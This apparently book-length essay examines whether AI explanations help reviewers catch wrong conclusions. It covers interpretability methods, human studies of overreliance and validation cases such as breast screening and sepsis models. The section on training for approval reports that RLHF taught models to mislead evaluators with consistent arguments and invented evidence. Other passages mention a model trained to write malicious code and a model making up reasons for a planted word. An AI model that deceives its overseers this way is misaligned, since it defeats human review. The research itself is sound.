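Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Most of the published prompts are short, and the answers are often a single word. If success were unrelated to whether a conclusion was correct, a rule requiring a satisfying graph would withhold about three quarters of correct conclusions without lowering the error rate.

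The rate is so low for several reasons. The replacement model had 30 million features but didn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graphs include "error nodes" for the part that nobody can interpret. The method also copies the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. In an example about French antonyms, one crucial interaction ran through attention, so the graph didn't show it. People also have to name and group the features, so the result depends partly on their judgement.

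### Asking a model about a planted thought

If models had some access to their own activations, they might describe their reasons instead of imitating human explanations. To test for such access, researchers need to know what a correct description would be. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore plants something for the model to report.

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The result is a pattern for that word.
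2. Tell the model that researchers may have planted a thought in it, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the pattern to the activations while the model reads and answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports a planted thought before mentioning the word, and then names the right idea.

The order matters in the last step because a model that has already written about bread could identify the topic from its own text, without access to its activations.

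Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey planted 50 different words at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released models made no false reports in 100 trials with nothing planted. The planted patterns also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. The model therefore seems to have some access to its internal states, though that access was unreliable even at the settings that worked best. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the pattern.

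A second experiment comes closer to asking a model for its reasons. The model read a sentence and named the word that came to mind, but the researchers replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If the researchers had planted the pattern for "bread" in its activations before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason why it had come to mind. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant the word, but its explanation was still false.

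Other researchers have found similar abilities in models outside Anthropic. Macar reports that open-weight models detect planted concepts at modest rates with no false positives, and that the ability appears only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that open-source models can detect that something is odd even when they can't reliably tell what it is. An explanation requirement depends on the model being able to tell what influenced it. If the bridge model could report only that something unusual had influenced it, the engineers would have a reason to look further, but they would still have to find the date stamp themselves.

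### What a model can put into words

Low success rates might mean that models have access to only part of their own computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for that part in several Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a given set of activations makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculate

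J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer),

where h(layer) is the list of activations at that layer and h(final) is the list at the last layer. The fraction measures how much a tiny change in the first list changes the second, at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 varied texts, so it reflects what the activations usually lead to and not what they happen to do in one sentence. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the table that the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

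The highest-scoring words often name ideas that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". The team replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate idea changed the answer to match 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

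To test whether these patterns are special, the team asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's full pattern for each concept into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping in the readable part of a different item's pattern put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. A small part of the model's internal state therefore seems to determine most of what it can report.

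Much of what the model does makes no use of the part the lens reads. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, although the pattern affected only the answers to the questions.

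Besides showing ideas that don't affect the answer, the lens can miss information that does. The model could continue a text and break its lines at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, but they appeared when the team asked it for the character count.

Asking a model about its simple biases may therefore fail to uncover them. The association between a date stamp and a crack needs no intermediate steps, so it may work like line-breaking and never reach the part that the model can describe. When the team suppressed the ten strongest lens patterns at each token, the model could answer almost no two-step questions, but its scores on MMLU and sentiment classification barely changed. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning, apparently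 because the written steps replaced some that it would otherwise have had to do internally.

The lens can still give useful warnings. It showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" inside a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. But Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it covers only ideas that correspond to a single token, and its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also handled small numbers poorly, either because the model computes with them elsewhere or because the number words don't match the model's internal patterns. A reading with no suspicious words is therefore much weaker evidence than a reading that contains them.

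### What a certificate for one conclusion would need

A developer might want to turn such measurements into a certificate, as Lean does for proofs. If the firm wanted to certify that the date stamp played no part in one crack report, the road authority would have to be able to check this without trusting the firm.

The certificate would first have to be complete enough to rule out other routes from the stamp to the report. A rule could limit the size of the error nodes in an attribution graph, which show how much the graph leaves unexplained, but even a small unexplained part can matter. In the experiment on naming a sport, an account that covered 93% of the variance could have missed nearly everything that determined the model's report. The firm would need to show that the unexplained part can't change this particular conclusion, and none of these methods can do that.

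It would also need causal tests on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped their features before measuring what happened when they changed them, which made it harder to fit the interpretation to the result. But many of their interventions needed patterns much stronger than those that occur naturally. Turning a request for an antonym into one for a synonym took six times the normal strength. An effect at that strength shows what the feature can do, but the feature may do much less in an ordinary case.

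A test that finds no effect is also inconclusive. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used one route through Texas and another that led more directly from Dallas to Austin. If either route alone is enough to produce the answer, blocking the other won't change it. To rule out the date stamp as an influence, the firm would have to block its possible routes in combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of routes.

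The remaining obstacle is the computation and human work these measurements require. Probes take little extra computation because they read activations that the model produces anyway, but engineers must know in advance what to look for and have examples to train on. An attribution graph doesn't require them to know what to look for, but it explains only one output token and takes an expert to read. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, each with its own graph. Boppana and colleagues note that traditional interpretability tools scale poorly to very long texts, and that regenerating a chain many times to see which steps matter can take too much computation with the largest models.

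None of these methods comes close to fully certifying a conclusion that took long reasoning. They can support narrower claims, such as that erasing one particular pattern inside the model changes this report. Masking the photograph can't remove a bias learned in training, so erasing a pattern inside the model may be the only direct test for one.

The authority could repeat that test only if it had the model's weights. With an open-weight model, it could hire engineers to run the test. The Claude models in these experiments are closed, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's measurements. Accepting a certificate from the developer of a closed model would mean trusting that developer in the same way.

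## Experiments on people who read explanations

Even if the firm could give the road authority a fully faithful explanation of a crack report, someone would still have to read the explanation and notice when the report is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice such errors, mostly with tasks much simpler than inspecting a bridge.

### Two kinds of error

Most of the experiments compare people who answer the same questions with different amounts of help.

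1. Some people answer alone.
2. Others also see the AI's answer, often with a figure for its confidence.
3. Others see the AI's answer and an explanation.

The researchers use questions whose answers they know and make sure the AI gets some of them wrong. They can then measure overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept (w in the filter arithmetic), and wrongful rejection as the share of its correct answers that people reject (1 − r).

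Reviewers see the AI's conclusion whether or not it comes with an explanation, so the useful comparison is between those who get an explanation and those who don't. Comparing people who get an explanation with people who work without the AI can be misleading. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained itself. But the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

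*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a more extreme version of this problem. The paper reports that participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made them more likely to follow the advice would have raised their accuracy, so the result can't show whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors.

Fok and Weld object in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that accepting a wrong answer isn't always a mistake on the reader's part. A reader who is right 60% of the time should defer, when unsure, to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. This is a fair way to judge the reader, but a publication rule is meant to keep wrong conclusions from the public, so it fails whenever one gets through, even if the reviewer acted sensibly.

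### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that participants couldn't improve their accuracy just by always agreeing with it. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 for each version of three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive. In the third, they answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the LSAT questions correctly.

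For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the tasks. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out.

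Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation were 5% more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and started to trust it less. Reviewers of new conclusions rarely get such quick feedback.

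The team also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves. A reviewer's job is easier in this respect, because she can hold back a doubtful conclusion without knowing the right one.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) gives little support for the idea that explanations more faithful than the post-hoc tool's highlighted words would work better. In several experiments with several thousand participants, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see the model's internal workings were less likely to correct it when it made a large mistake.

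One possible reason is that participants had too much to read and overlooked what was unusual about the apartment. When the researchers reanalyzed their first two experiments, they found that the people with the most information did worst, including at predicting the model's output. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, a completely faithful explanation can make readers worse at catching errors.

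### Clinicians and biased models

Experts might be harder to mislead. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested this with nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The team randomly assigned 226 of them to see an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

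The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. Compared with their accuracy without AI, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, and 11.3 points less accurate when they saw a biased model's predictions. Explanations did not prevent this drop in accuracy.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explanations will reveal problems like the date stamp, because a biased model repeats the same kind of mistake, which should be easier to notice than an isolated one. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour as saying that much work remains to develop explanations clinicians can understand, so better explanations might help more. The experiment tested only one kind of explanation on short case descriptions.

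A smaller study of specialists also found little benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

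### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People may not think an explanation is worth the effort of reading. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. If so, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone.

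In five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest, which had 50 squares on each side. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is fairly quick.

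The form of the explanation mattered too. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right" and so on did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. When the highlighted path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried that version.

People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, catching and fixing all its mistakes earns an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the higher rate earns half a cent per maze. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about how people decide, readers will therefore check less as systems become more reliable, unless each remaining mistake has worse consequences for them.

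These experiments show what an unusually good explanation can do. The researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error, and readers needed no expertise to recognise a wall. A real system can give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no visible error.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a highlighted path to a certificate, because both make a solution much easier to check than to find. Highlighted words in a film review may show why the model classified it as positive, but they don't make that answer much easier to check, because the reviewer might have praised the special effects and then called the film terrible.

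They support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies, showing whether people with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it did just as well without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classified the LSAT arguments from Bansal and colleagues as not allowing verification, although an LSAT question contains most of what a careful reader needs to test an argument.

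In their view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, though a faithful explanation can help engineers find faults in a model or predict how the model will do on new cases. This supports asking for a justification when deciding whether to publish one conclusion. For example, a crack report that identifies the weld and marks the dark line shows an inspector where to put the probe, while a score for every pixel may not.

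Checking an explanation can often confirm a conclusion but not refute it. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the exit may still be right. Likewise, a bad argument that a weld is cracked doesn't show that the weld is sound. A reviewer who rejects every conclusion with a faulty explanation will therefore reject some correct ones.

### Explanations written by language models

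Language models usually explain their answers in fluent paragraphs, which take longer to check than a path drawn through a maze. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read such explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if people were guessing.

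People scored about 59 to 60% on a measure of how well they could tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 75 to 78%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging which answers were right. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model wrote only how sure it was, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

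The team also simulated matching the wording to the model's internal probability, so that the model wrote "I am not sure" when that probability was low. People became better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers didn't improve because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model. For these models and questions, a reviewer would have learned more from the model's probability than from its written reasons.

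Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links to sources separately. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and showed them a fictional AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
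|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, which is why people who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. Explanations increased agreement with both, but more so with correct answers, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell slightly, from 53.8% to 51.4%. Explanations can therefore increase overreliance and still make people slightly better at filtering out wrong answers. Sources led to less overreliance than explanations did and lowered the share to 48.2%, which is barely better than the 50% that would result from accepting every answer.

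Most people (189 of the 308) did not open any of the source links. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open links.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people said they would ask one 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it included an explanation. This is worrying for a rule requiring explanations before publication, because asking the author further questions is one of the best ways for a reviewer to find an error.

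Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

Two experiments from 2026 reached different results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated a situation in which people could not check the answer. Chains of thought and post-hoc explanations both made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Only "dual explanation", which gives readers both sides, made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

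*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used LSAT questions and found a large benefit from ordinary explanations. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the right answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These results imply that the AI answered about 60% of the questions correctly, so people did better than the AI alone when they read explanations and worse when they saw only its answers.

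The verifiability account could explain why the two experiments differ. Readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the text of the question, but participants in the first experiment had nothing to check the explanation against. The account doesn't explain why the arguments in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task didn't help. Those arguments were at most two sentences long, which may have given readers too little to check.

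### Training for approval

Readers catch some wrong conclusions because the explanation is clumsy or contradicts itself. Training can remove these signs. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to earn high scores from the second. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the outputs.

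In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had the passage and three minutes for each question. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

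The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved their outputs more often. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward was modeled on people's ratings of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was modeled on the general preferences of chatbot users. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

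Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, whereas Kirchner and colleagues trained their sneaky prover to win approval for wrong solutions. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass every test the evaluators wrote.

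The evaluators used the full three minutes for each reading question both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the team instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. Rewarding the model for approval therefore seems to have caused most of the problem.

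The experiment used small models, and programs earned their reward by passing the two easiest tests rather than from human ratings. The team chose those tests because the evaluators tended to write simple tests themselves. But the reward agreed with the evaluators' judgements almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

If developers trained their systems on reviewers' decisions, the reviewers would probably not notice the effect, because they would see better-written explanations and approve more of them.

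### Reviewers and crowd workers

Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study spent about 17 seconds on each beer or book review and about a minute on each LSAT question. A journal reviewer may have weeks, can question the author and can repeat the work. Explanations should help most under these conditions, which none of the experiments reproduced. The results are therefore much better evidence about a rule under which an official skims a paragraph before approving a report than about careful peer review.

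The effect of expertise is harder to assess because experts are difficult to recruit. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned physicians to a group without AI or to one of three groups that saw different forms of language-model output. Each group had only 23 to 30 members, so the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The results from clinicians, neurosurgeons and programmers don't suggest that expertise alone protects people, but all of them worked through set cases. Someone reviewing a result in her own narrow field may know much more about where such results go wrong.

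The experiments also needed questions with known answers, and the AI was often wrong, in up to half the cases. A reviewer of new conclusions has no answer key, and if the system is reliable, she may not see an error for months. Both differences probably make errors harder to catch.

A journal could reduce overreliance by asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the AI's explanation. Fok and Weld point to evidence that people who see an explanation before forming their own view tend to anchor on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures such as making people wait for the explanation reduced overreliance, but people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. A journal could also require the best case against a conclusion along with the case for it, although there is still little evidence that this helps.

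A journal could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by sending them some conclusions it knows to be wrong, half with explanations and half without. It would need to include correct conclusions too, since reviewers who reject everything would otherwise appear to be perfect. The reviewers would have to agree in advance to spend some of their time on planted errors.

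## Trials and track records of systems that do not explain themselves

An explanation requirement does little good if another check catches the same errors equally well. The main alternative is validation, which means testing how often a system is right on new cases without asking why. Hospitals, biologists and weather services already rely on some systems because they have been validated. Their experience shows what a good track record can establish and which errors it can hide.

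### What a track record measures

If the bridge model was right about 970 of 1,000 earlier welds, its average success rate is 97%, but the road authority wants to know about one particular weld.

A system can help by attaching a confidence to each conclusion. The system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its observed success rate. Suppose the bridge model reports 600 cracks with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. Inspectors examine every weld and confirm 570 reports in the first group, or 95%, and 280 in the second, or 70%, so the model is calibrated. If they had confirmed only 480 in the first group, or 80%, the model would have been overconfident.

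Calibration alone doesn't make a model's scores useful. The model was right about 850 of the 1,000 reports, so a model that attached 85% to every report would also be calibrated, but it wouldn't help the authority decide which welds to inspect first. Researchers therefore also measure how well a system separates positive cases from negative ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

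A good average can also hide poor results in a subgroup. Of the 600 reports with 95% confidence, 30 were wrong. Suppose 50 of the 600 photographs came from the camera that prints the date, and 25 of the 30 errors were among them. The model is still calibrated over all 600, but it is right only half the time for that camera. If the authority buys more of these cameras, the success rate will fall even though the model hasn't changed. This is an example of shift, where new cases differ from the tested ones. Sorting the results by camera would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of doing it.

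### A randomised trial in breast screening

Some of the best evidence for using an opaque system comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives the system used, Transpara, as an example of a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns to recognise patterns in images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan.

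The AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that the system also highlighted suspicious findings. A highlight shows a radiologist where to look, but not why the network reacted to that spot.

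| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the earlier analysis of the trial that produced the detection figures. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do, without a significant rise in false alarms.

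Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't necessarily help patients. A count of detections also leaves out the cancers that screening missed. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These include cancers that both the system and the radiologist missed, which are the hardest errors to notice.

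The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The team had decided in advance to accept the AI if the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance. The subtitle of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is correct as a count but suggests more than the trial showed.

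Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found. With AI, it was 6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55, or about 80.5%. The improvement over standard reading was statistically significant, but it came largely from the extra detections, so a system that found many harmless cancers could also score well. The European position paper takes it as a sign of real benefit that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would be more convincing.

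MASAI shows that hospitals can find out whether using an unexplained score leads to more missed cancers without knowing why the AI gave that score. The trial didn't test whether the AI could safely report results alone, because radiologists still read every scan.

The result also applies to only one version of the software. In Norwegian data, the newer version of Transpara gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. The newer version is probably better, but nobody has tested it in the same way. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar difficulty with a Google system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without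 letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

### Predictions published with a confidence score

The AlphaFold database, which contains more than 200 million predicted protein structures, is probably the largest publication of unexplained conclusions in science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units that make up the protein. Working out a single structure by experiment can take months or years.

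AlphaFold gives no reasons for a predicted shape, but it gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how closely the structure around it would match an experimental one. Biologists can generally rely on regions that score above 90, and the database carries a warning not to interpret regions below 50. A separate measure covers the relative position of different parts, because AlphaFold can predict two halves of a protein accurately but place them at the wrong angle to each other.

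Biologists have good reason to take these scores seriously. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet released, so its developers couldn't have fitted it to the answers. Researchers have since compared many other predictions with experiments. The evidence is weaker for proteins unlike those that experimenters can study, and most of the 200 million have no experimental structure to compare with.

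Weather forecasters get feedback much faster. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued operational forecasts from a machine-learned system, AIFS, since February 2025. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this to forecast later days. ECMWF also runs a conventional system that calculates the weather from physical equations, so it can compare both with what happens. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the conventional system's. AIFS is also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones will be but worse at predicting their strength, which it tends to underestimate. A forecaster who knows this can use AIFS for a cyclone's position and the conventional system for its strength, without knowing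 why either is better.

The same comparisons also show when a change in a system's inputs has made it less accurate, without anyone needing an explanation of an individual forecast. AIFS starts from an estimate of the current weather that comes from the physical system, and in 2026 ECMWF made that estimate more accurate. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that this improvement increased the old AIFS's errors in surface temperature by up to 20%. The system had learned from the older, less accurate estimates. In a research update in the *ECMWF Updates* slides (2026), Tony McNally describes the increase in errors as unexpected and explains that AIFS recovered only after retraining.

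But accuracy scores did not reveal every error. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that machine-learned models can produce impossible results, such as negative rainfall, and describes a final layer that keeps certain outputs within physical limits. The old AIFS also misrepresented how air rises and sinks in the tropics, and Clare and colleagues write that correcting this did not directly improve the scores. Scientists recognised the error by comparing the forecasts with physics, which requires knowledge of how the atmosphere behaves but not an account of the model's reasoning.

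### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme, organ-damaging response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health-software company Epic released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documentation and related studies put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

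Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospitals used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic replied that the threshold was low and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. This is true, but the model would also miss more patients at a higher threshold, and its AUC, which covers all thresholds, would not change.

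The test showed how badly the model performed, but explaining why required examining how Epic had built it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, describes two problems. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input, so if a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the patient's score could rise and alert the doctor to sepsis she already suspected.

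Researchers later measured how much this mattered, using records of 77,000 adults. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model scored patients with sepsis higher than patients without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those made before a blood culture was first ordered. By that measure, most of the model's apparent skill came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

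The researchers knew which predictions to exclude because they knew what went into the model, and validation then showed how little skill remained. Validating the model on the whole stay would have made it look excellent.

The case suggests that a readable model is not necessarily safe. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) identifies the original model as a penalised logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted inputs and is among the easiest models to read. Epic says that its customers' administrators could see the full formula. Hundreds of hospitals still used the model, and the researchers who tested it in 2021 described their test as the first independent validation. The formula could protect patients only if someone examined it and understood the role of antibiotics in it.

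Results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. One reason is that hospitals treat different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

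Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many small decision trees and is harder to interpret. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the flagged visits did not involve sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients.

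These figures don't measure whether patients benefit. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients flagged by Epic's model got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients with usual care. That was one hospital's study, but it shows why a model with a mediocre AUC may still help patients. An alert can get a busy team to act on something they already half suspect.

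### The pneumonia model that nobody used

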